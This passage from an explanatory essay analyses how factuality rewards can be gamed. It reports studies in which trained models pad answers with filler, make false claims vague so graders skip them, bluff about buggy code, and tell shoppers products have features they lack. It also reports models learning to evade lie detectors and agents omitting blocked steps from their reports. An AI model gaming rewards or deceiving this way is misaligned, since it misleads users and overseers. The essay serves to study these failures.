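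4. It then guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards, however late.

The theorem is that a detector can succeed for a list of worlds if and only if a learner could use the same true statements to work out which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists allow this, and very few do.

A hypothetical registry of drug trials shows the difficulty. Its trial numbers may continue forever or end at some point. A chatbot claims that every number belongs to a genuine trial, and the detector has so far seen trials 1 to 40. Trial 41 may appear next, or it may not exist. If the detector keeps flagging the claim as false, it will be wrong when the numbers never end, but if it eventually stops flagging it, it will be wrong when they end at 40. No rule for switching between the two guesses works in every case.

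Some lists do allow detection. If each world consisted of the multiples of one number, the smallest true number would eventually appear and identify the world. Karbasi and colleagues give this list as an example where detection is impossible. That appears to be a mistake in the example, and it does not affect the theorem.

Labelled errors change the result. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every list of worlds they consider if every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. The detector can presume that the chatbot is truthful until it sees a statement labelled false that the chatbot produces. If there is such a statement, its label will eventually appear.

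They argue that detection must be even harder in practice, because the detector in their theorem has unlimited computing power and error-free data. In other ways, though, an evaluator's task is easier. The detector must settle whether a model ever produces a falsehood, while an evaluator only wants to estimate how often it does, and a real grader can search for sources that refute a claim. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good estimate of the rate of hidden errors.

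The positive result is also of limited help because it assumes that someone can label every falsehood correctly. Labels are most likely to be missing for the errors that the grader also misses, such as the false explanation for the fall in emergency visits.

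## What a factuality reward pays for

Developers can use a factuality score to train a model as well as to test it. When they do, errors that the scoring method misses matter more, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they are true.

### From a score to a training signal

The usual technique is reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
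2. An extractor lists the claims in each answer, and a grader checks them.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into one number for each answer, called the reward.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A cheaper "offline" version collects and scores the answers once, then trains the model on pairs of better and worse ones.

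A model doesn't need a plan to exploit the formula. Its answers vary by chance, and if the ones that phrase doubtful claims vaguely score higher, vague phrasing becomes more common. There are at least six ways for the reward to rise:

- *Know more.* A better-informed model makes fewer errors of every kind, but a few thousand training prompts probably add little knowledge.
- *Look things up.* This works only if the model has a search tool and reads what it finds.
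- *Abstain.* A model that declines to answer says nothing false.
- *Say less.* It is easier to get one fact right than fifty.
- *Add filler.* Filler claims are true claims that do not help to answer the question but raise the score.
- *Phrase falsehoods so that the extractor skips them*, for example as advice or opinion.

Knowledge and searching make answers better. Abstaining and saying less remove falsehoods, but they also remove information that a reader may need. Filler and vague phrasing can raise the score without removing any falsehood.

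### Paying for only part of the work

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity or clear thinking. Stronger incentives for the measured task can therefore worsen the overall result, and a fixed salary may be better than a bonus.

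The argument depends on three conditions. The tasks must compete for the worker's effort, so that more work on one makes work on the other harder. The employer must be unable to measure the neglected task well enough to pay for it too. And the worker must be willing to do some of the neglected task without a bonus, because otherwise a bonus for the other task could not reduce it. When work on one task makes the other easier, paying for one can improve both.

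The economic argument applies to language models only by analogy, because a model has no effort to divide. The equivalent of the first condition is that the changes that raise the score also make unmeasured claims less accurate, which may not happen. A model's explanations may improve along with its dates and doses if training makes it rely more on what it has learned well, but they won't if training mostly changes its phrasing. The argument is a reason to check the unmeasured claims, but it can't be used to predict the result.

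### A reward worked through

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a reward that tries to prevent several of these shortcuts. The team, mostly from Meta, shares members with the one behind FACTORY. For a correctly formatted answer, the reward is

R = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

T and S are again the numbers of extracted and supported claims, here from VeriScore. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

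The first term is close to factual precision. The extra 1 avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims and also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim scores only 1/2 if that claim is supported, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 30 scores 30/31, or about 0.97.

The table uses the earlier answer, which has 30 extracted claims, 24 supported and six false. It shows how different changes affect the first term.

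| Change to the answer | S | T | S / (1 + T) | False messages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Ten true filler claims added | 34 | 40 | 0.83 | 6 |
| Six false claims made vague enough to skip | 24 | 24 | 0.96 | 6 |
| Six false claims deleted | 24 | 24 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Six false claims corrected | 30 | 30 | 0.97 | 0 |

Correcting the six claims raises the reward by only 0.01 more than making them vague. A vague answer with ten filler claims would receive a reward of 34/35, slightly more than the corrected answer.

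The relevance term can discourage filler. In Chen and colleagues' main model, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so an answer loses 0.1 if the judge stops preferring it. Adding ten filler claims gains only about 0.06, and it would take 25 to offset that loss. Making the six false claims vague gains 0.19, which is more than the whole relevance term. The judge may not penalize the vague version anyway, and could even prefer it to an answer with the six claims deleted, because the vague version still appears to address everything the user asked.

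### What happened in training

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, including FACTORY and FactBench. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 of its own answers, chosen for high precision, and then trained it with the reward on about 4,000 other prompts. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows averages over the six sets.

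| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
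| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward included only the precision term, precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model won only 43.5 percent of the comparisons. Adding the detail term raised precision further but also lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. An early version had answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling Wildes an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

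The relevance term largely fixed this. Precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the trained model won 54.4 percent of the comparisons. It also made more supported claims per answer, so it did not raise precision just by saying less.

The number of unsupported claims per answer fell by about 11, but it is harder to tell what happened to the falsehoods. Some may have been corrected, some removed, and some reworded in a form that VeriScore skips. All three changes would lower the count in the same way. GPT-4o's comparisons don't show which occurred, because they measure how well an answer follows the user's instructions. Chen and colleagues used different models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, which guards against the quirks of one grader, but both versions are designed to skip the same kinds of sentence. They acknowledge that training against VeriScore could bias a model towards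 the metric's quirks and that no humans checked the answers.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. FLAME and FactAlign learn offline from answers with better and worse factuality scores. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards for short questions with known answers and also reward some refusals. The table shows precision on biographies and on a set of general requests, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, in percent.

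| Method | Biographies | General requests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 59.8 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 58.2 | 40.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2 | 62.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 10.1 | 17.0 |

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. FAITH's lead on biographies means little, because the FAITH model learned to reply in about one word. Chen and colleagues' method lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, but almost all of that loss came from the first round of fine-tuning, before the reward had any effect.

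Amatya and colleagues also used a language model to identify filler. For every method that still produced long answers, the model flagged filler claims in about two fifths of them. The reward from Chen and colleagues' formula rose with the number of filler claims.

This confirms that the formula rewards filler, but not that training produced the filler. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each biography by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. On general requests, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. Most of the filler was probably there before training. The filter was also too strict. Among the removed claims whose relevance two researchers agreed on, only 55 percent were irrelevant. After filtering, Chen and colleagues' method had a small but statistically significant advantage on biographies,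 with an F1@K of 0.342 against 0.325.

The reproduction has other limits. It used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method. It trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to the model, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the whole model. It ran their method for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. The reward barely rose, so the run can't show what a model does to reach a much higher reward.

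Some of the published gains held up in tests closer to the original conditions. FactAlign's released model made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims and 6 percent more supported ones than the model it came from. A 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME improved on biographies, but it won 37.7 percent of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, below the published 51.2 percent. It seems possible to raise these scores, but with more difficulty and greater drawbacks than the original papers suggest.

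### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Short questions create a different incentive. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, points out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks OpenAI examined score answers this way, so adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not remove the incentive.

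OpenAI proposes to fix this by stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

The penalty for a wrong answer has to suit the model's ability. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the average reward for answering is 3p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 hard questions, it refused 93 percent of them, compared with 10 percent before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent because the measure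 leaves out refusals, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The first term of Chen and colleagues' reward, S/(1 + T), also has a confidence target, although nobody chose it. Adding a claim raises the term on average if the chance that the grader marks it as supported is higher than the term's current value. In a poor answer with 12 supported claims out of 28, that value is 12/29, or 0.41, so even a guess that is more likely wrong than right can raise the term's expected value. In an answer with 24 supported claims out of 24, the current value is 0.96, so adding a claim with a 90 percent chance of support lowers it on average.

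Right-or-wrong grading rewards specific guesses, such as "September 30" when the model has evidence only for "autumn". When an answer is otherwise good, a reward based on extracted claims instead encourages the model to delete a doubtful claim or make it too vague to extract. This incentive grows as the rest of the answer improves.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a simple version of this choice by asking a model whether a short computer program was correct. If the model answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, which software could check. The answer "correct" needed no proof and was rewarded without a check, so the model was always rewarded for calling a buggy program correct.

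Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a valid failing input, and p the probability that the model's attempt at one is valid. The bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so to a first approximation training should favour honesty if pr is greater than b. For example, if r is 1 and p is 0.7, training should favour honesty when b is below 0.7.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, two small coding models, and school mathematics problems that a model could decline to answer. Across the seven set-ups, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the honest answer nearly gone. Runs well below 1 usually collapsed, but some just below it recovered because the model became better at finding valid proofs during training. In one set-up, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

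A control experiment tested this explanation by rewarding honest attempts at random, whether or not they were valid, with the same average reward as under the real checker. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the real checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Real checking therefore helped by improving the model's skill as well as by setting the right average reward for honest attempts.

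A larger reward for the honest answer did not always help. When pr/b was 3, the two coding models began to report bugs that weren't there, and they labeled only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before this training.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles. A simple classifier, fitted before the training, could still use this activity to distinguish the true cases from the false ones, even though the models' answers no longer did. The false answers therefore did not come from a loss of knowledge.

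A vague falsehood resembles the bluff in that a grader can't fault it, while a specific claim earns a reward only if the evidence supports it. The comparison is limited because these models were small, chose between two verdicts, and were deliberately rewarded for the unchecked one. Still, the result suggests that a model has less to gain from being vague when it gets specific claims right more often, so improving its accuracy could help even without better grading.

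### Whether repaired rewards close the gap

Several groups have changed the reward or the training data to prevent shortcuts. For hidden errors, what matters most is whether training still penalizes a false claim that the model has phrased so that an extractor skips it.

*All-or-nothing rewards* give a score of 1 if the grader finds no error in the answer and 0 otherwise. Filler can't offset an error under this rule, and each extra claim is another chance to fail. If every claim independently has a 95 percent chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes about 21 percent of the time and one with 10 claims about 60 percent, so the rule favours short answers. If the grader relies on an extractor, errors in claims the extractor misses still go unpenalised. The rule may strengthen the incentive to write such claims, because an answer with one remaining error scores 1 instead of 0 if the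 extractor misses that error.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with one based on VeriScore's usual score and found nearly the same results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.1 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 68.0 with the VeriScore-based one. For Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the average by as much as a point.

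*Calibration-aware generation*, Luo and colleagues' own method, uses the reasoning a model writes before it answers. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, and a step is labeled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and to answer from the reliable parts. The method raised Llama's average score to 71.8 and made the Qwen models' answers about 60 percent shorter.

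This does not solve the problem either, because the labels come from extracted claims. A step with three supported facts and a false explanation that VeriScore skips would count as fully reliable. Toning down unreliable content could also turn a false claim into one that the extractor no longer lists. That could appear as an improvement in Luo and colleagues' results, because those results also come from VeriScore.

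*Knowledge-consistency rewards* are meant to keep a model within what it already knows without making it too cautious. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. The model being trained is rewarded for covering the checklist and for a high average truthfulness score on the claims extracted from its new answer. A small model trained on checked claims computes that score, so training requires no searches.

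When Li and colleagues rewarded truthfulness without the checklist, precision on one benchmark rose from 44 to 72 percent, but recall fell from 66 to 37 percent. On FACTORY, the trained model won only 15 percent of comparisons with the original model. When the reward also included the checklist, precision on the first benchmark was 55 percent, recall was 68 percent, and the trained model won 66 percent of the comparisons on FACTORY.

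The checklist removes some of the incentive to be vague, because a model that is vague about a listed fact loses credit for covering it. But the reward doesn't penalize a falsehood outside the list if the extractor skips it. One variant of the reward gives full marks for truthfulness when the extractor finds no claims beyond the checklist, so a model could get full marks by covering the list and phrasing everything else as opinion.

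Sentence-by-sentence rewards take some account of vague statements. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence of a model's reasoning as 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. They then add the average to a reward for the right final answer. A vague sentence scores 0 but still counts in the average, so making a false sentence vague raises the reward, but by only 1 point before averaging, compared with 2 for correcting it.

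*Precision terms in rubric training* come closest to closing the route. A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain, and training on rubrics alone encourages a model to include as much as possible. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) found that medical answers became nearly four times as long under such a reward and won only 3 percent of comparisons with the original model's. The paper's alternative, FORK, splits the answer into sentences and discards only greetings, headings and similar material. Precision is the share of the remaining sentences that a judge model considers both necessary and factually correct, and the reward combines it with coverage of the rubric. With FORK, answers were about 45 percent longer than the original model's and won 68 percent of the comparisons.

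The next table applies four of these rules to the answer with 24 supported and six false claims, counting only the part of each reward that concerns accuracy. The values hold if each sentence contains one claim, all 24 supported claims are necessary, and the grader recognises all six false claims in their original wording.

| Rule | Unchanged | Ten filler claims added | Six false claims made vague | Six false claims corrected |
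|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average truthfulness of extracted claims | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of 1, 0 and −1 per sentence | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of sentences necessary and correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranges depend on the evidence and the grader. Under the sentence-by-sentence rule, filler raises the average only if the supplied evidence happens to support it. Under FORK's rule, making false claims vague raises the score as much as correcting them if the judge accepts the vague versions, but doesn't raise it if the judge still recognises them as false.

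FORK's judge decides from the prompt and the sentence alone, without searching for evidence. On a sample of 40 answers, its correctness verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models, and its necessity verdicts at 0.53. It might reject "Carry on with your blood-pressure tablets as normal" if it had learned about a dangerous interaction. It would probably accept "I think it's just as good a choice at 70 as at 40" unless it had learned that no trial of the drug included anyone over 50. Counting every sentence ensures that falsehoods are judged whatever their grammar, but a falsehood that the judge can't recognise still earns full credit.

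## Whether training moves falsehoods into forms that are harder to detect

A factuality reward can give a model credit for making a false claim vague, but that doesn't prove that training teaches models to do this. Training might also make the model more accurate on claims the grader never checks. Displacement is a rise in uncheckable errors caused by training against checkable ones. To demonstrate it, a study has to compare the same model before and after training, with a training signal that catches some errors and misses others. The study also needs an independent record of the truth that covers the missed errors.

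### What would count as displacement

Take the earlier example of a grader that catches 12 false claims in every 100 and misses 8 before training, then catches only 4 afterwards. The number it misses could have changed in several ways:

| | Caught | Missed | All false claims | Missed, as a share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Both kinds of error fall | 4 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
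| Only checkable errors fall | 4 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Partial displacement | 4 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Full displacement | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

If training reduces only the checkable errors, users are better off, but two thirds of the remaining errors are now ones the grader misses. Researchers who looked only at the trained model could mistake this larger share for displacement. Only a rise in the number of missed errors would be evidence of displacement.

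Even a rise in the hidden rate can mislead if the answers get shorter. If training removes 50 accurate claims from an answer with 100 claims and 8 missed errors, the hidden rate doubles from 8 to 16 percent with no new falsehoods. Evaluators should therefore count missed errors per answer as well as per claim. They also need a control, such as a copy of the model trained for just as long with a reward that ignores accuracy, because other parts of training can cause errors too. The first round of fine-tuning did so in Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method.

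### Partial checks on firms and politicians

Economists have found something close to displacement among taxpayers. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador, where the tax authority could cross-check revenue much more easily than costs. The firms had declared less revenue than the authority's outside records indicated. When the authority notified them of the gap, they reported more revenue, but also 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little more tax.

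The firms were correcting returns they had already filed, so the notices could not have changed what they had spent. Some of the extra costs they reported may still have been genuine, because a firm that hides sales might also leave out the costs of making them.

An experiment with politicians had a more encouraging result, but it is harder to interpret. Before the 2012 US elections, Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than others to receive a negative rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. But fact-checkers rate only the statements they choose to check. Ratings would probably also have improved if legislators had replaced false statistics with true but misleading ones.

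Firms and politicians can change their behaviour deliberately, whereas reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring answers more common. The human cases are a reason to look for displacement in language models, but they can't show that it happens there.

### Training a shopping assistant to please customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training for user satisfaction changed what a model told customers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from ratings of the answers or from a model that predicts those ratings.

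The main experiment took place in a simulated marketplace. A customer chooses among three products and asks for a feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, with some entries left blank, but the customer sees only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. A judge model then recorded what the assistant had told the customer about the feature.

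The next table shows how often two small Llama models said that the product had the feature, in percent.

| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

After training, both models usually told customers that the product had what they wanted, whatever the table showed. This claim was false when the feature was absent, and unfounded but possibly true when the entry was blank.

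Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception substantially more when the truth was unknown. Odds ratios show how large the difference was. The odds of a claim are the share of cases in which the model makes it divided by the share in which it doesn't. For Llama-3-8b:

- No information: (0.845 / 0.155) ÷ (0.209 / 0.791) = about 21
- Feature absent: (0.679 / 0.321) ÷ (0.118 / 0.882) = about 16

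For Llama-2-7b, the ratios are about 13 and 11. The difference for Llama-3-8b is statistically significant but modest, and depends on the measure. Unfounded claims became about four times as common, and false claims almost six times. The result is therefore poor evidence that training favours claims that are harder to refute. It is hard to see why training would have done so here, because the customer couldn't see the table in either case.

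### Indifference to the truth

The trained model could have made these claims because it had become worse at reading the table. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether each product had the feature and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its answers to the customer, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Suppose a model's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it says yes to the first two and no to the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it gives the opposite answers, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar's statements also depend on its beliefs. If it says yes only to the products at 0.9 and 0.1, r is 0 and the index is 1.

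The index rose by about 0.29 after training, meaning that the models' claims had become less closely tied to their beliefs. This suggests that the models still had the information but their claims reflected it less faithfully. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly found that the internal activity of their bluffing models still distinguished true cases from false ones.

The index works only if a model's beliefs and claims both vary. If a model answers yes to every question, the correlation can't be calculated. A similar problem limits what can be concluded from a separate test in which GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, scores that would normally suggest almost complete indifference to the truth. The test used only scenarios in which the product had a known drawback, and the researchers measured whether the model disclosed it. If a model was almost equally confident that every drawback existed,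 its beliefs could hardly correlate with its disclosures, so even a fairly honest model could score close to 1.

### Four kinds of misleading language

A judge model also checked the answers for four kinds of misleading language. The table shows how much more often each appeared after training, on the marketplace scenarios and two other sets of prompts. The figures appear to be percentage points.

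| Form | What it means | Marketplace | Advice from AI assistants | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

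In one example of paltering, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter and asked for the cheapest. Before training, the assistant correctly named two models with the filter and recommended the cheaper one. After training, it recommended a third vacuum that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless. It didn't say it had no information about that vacuum's filter.

A factuality grader would miss most paltering, but it would probably count many of the unverified claims as unsupported. Both became much more common in the marketplace, so misleading language increased in general, with no sign that one kind was replacing the other.

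Paltering also became more closely associated with bad purchases. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much less value customers got from their purchases when each form was present. The estimated loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed at roughly 0.55. These associations may not be causal, since paltering may have been more common in scenarios where a good choice was already difficult.

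The counts of the four forms are less reliable than the counts of false product claims. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of answer and form. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The judge model matched the majority on 70 percent of the paltering questions and 90 percent of those about unverified claims. It always matched when at least eight of the ten people agreed, but this result excludes the difficult cases. In a second study, participants endorsed the judge's verdicts in 89 to 96 percent of their responses, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably influenced them.

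The study is limited as evidence of displacement mainly because its reward was approval rather than a fact check. It compares the same models before and after training and has a good record of the truth. But customers who saw only the prices could not penalise false claims about features, so the training had no checkable errors to reduce. The study shows what can happen when a reward favours pleasing answers and can't detect falsehoods. A factuality reward detects some falsehoods, which might prevent much of this.

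Prompting alone can also change which forms a model uses. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before answering, paltering and empty rhetoric became more common, while most models used fewer weasel words. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore needs to use the same instructions both times.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots.

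Approval rose after training in all three set-ups, but accuracy barely changed. The table shows the rise in approval and the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Set-up | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
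| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained story model selected or invented supporting evidence and made subtle causal mistakes in its arguments. The trained programming model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, but its programs were harder to read.

Of the three set-ups, the programming one comes closest to testing whether training moves errors into forms that are harder to detect. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The full set of tests, 34 on average, provided an independent measure of whether the program was correct. After training against the partial check, about as many programs were wrong as before, but people accepted more of the wrong ones.

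That could have happened without any new bugs. Suppose a program has one bug that the simple tests catch and another that they miss. If training removes the first bug, the program is better but still wrong, and the tests no longer catch it. The number of undetected wrong programs rises, although the number of undetected bugs does not. The same problem arises with long answers. An evaluator who marks each answer as right or wrong could conclude that errors had moved into forms that are harder to detect, when a count of separate claims would show no such move. The programs were also harder to read, which suggests that this effect is not the full explanation, but only a count of bugs could establish how much it leaves unexplained.

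The story results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model had never received the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model in training. It could therefore reward persuasive arguments but could not tell which were correct. The model in training received stories cut so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

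They then reran the general reward set-up with full stories for both models, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so much of the improvement came from access to the full story.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time to read a long source. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't explain why the model itself had to answer without most of the story. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and dispute only what this experiment shows about ordinary training.

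Together, the two studies suggest that training is more likely to improve accuracy when the model has enough information to answer correctly and the reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A grader that can't open a paywalled trial report has some of the same limits as the original reward model. Factuality training without a search tool is closer to the original set-up, because the model may also lack the information it needs.

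### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a more direct test, using a signal that caught some falsehoods and missed others. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful response and a deceptive one that contradicted information the model had been given. The signal came from a lie detector, which they trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity and used to label the training data.

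The researchers deliberately made successful lies attractive. An undetected lie had a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They simulated the people labelling the data with a fixed rule based on these values. If the detector catches a random share d of all lies, a lie is worth on average

2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than the value of the truth whenever d is above one third, so lying at random should have been a losing strategy against a detector that caught 70 percent of lies.

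But with reinforcement learning, detectors that caught less than about 70 percent of lies usually produced deceptive models. In one run with a detector that caught 57 percent, 93 percent of the final model's responses were lies. With a detector that caught 95 percent, 8 percent were lies. The average detection rate is misleading here because training reinforces whichever lies earn a high reward, so a detector with a consistent weakness can fail even if it catches most of the lies in a general sample.

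Deception stayed below 25 percent with realistic detectors when the model learned from a fixed set of response pairs instead of from responses it generated itself. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also kept it more honest, at least when the detector caught about 70 percent of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend both measures, along with a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies and a separate monitor not used in training.

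The threshold could be higher for more capable systems. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the most sensitive detectors worked partly because undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn from. When they used a stronger reward model with the same detector, training generally produced more deception.

Many factuality checkers would not meet the 90 percent standard. Even GPT-5 fell short of it on misstated rulings in Liu and colleagues' legal test. But the comparison exaggerates the danger, because Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. A factuality reward usually gives an undetected falsehood about as much credit as a true claim, so the incentive to produce falsehoods is weaker.

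The study also used only one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. It counted a response as deceptive only if it contradicted the information supplied, so a model that learned to mislead with true statements could have been classed as honest. A lie detector may not help with mistakes the model doesn't represent as false. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that almost perfectly recognised flaws deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance at identifying their trained model's wrong answers.

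### Evidence from newer models

Several results suggest that errors that are easy to detect and errors that are hard to detect can decrease together. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search reduced both reference failures and content-grounding failures. This shows that better information can reduce both kinds of error, although search isn't training against a grader.

On the same benchmark, the hallucination rate averaged over all four fields fell from 64.8 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning to 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Outside programming, this rate includes content-grounding failures, so the improvement is not limited to invented references. Because the benchmark compares two finished products, the scores don't show which part of the training was responsible. The benchmark also leaves out claims without citations, and errors could have moved into those claims.

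A recent result from OpenAI looks more like displacement. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Improper actions usually leave a trace in a log, but someone reading the final report may have no reason to suspect an omission.

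This pattern could have several causes. The models OpenAI compared may differ in much more than one training signal. OpenAI also says that the new models use fewer output tokens (the units of text a model writes), and a shorter report has less room for details about obstacles. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so part of the problem may lie in how the models select what to report.

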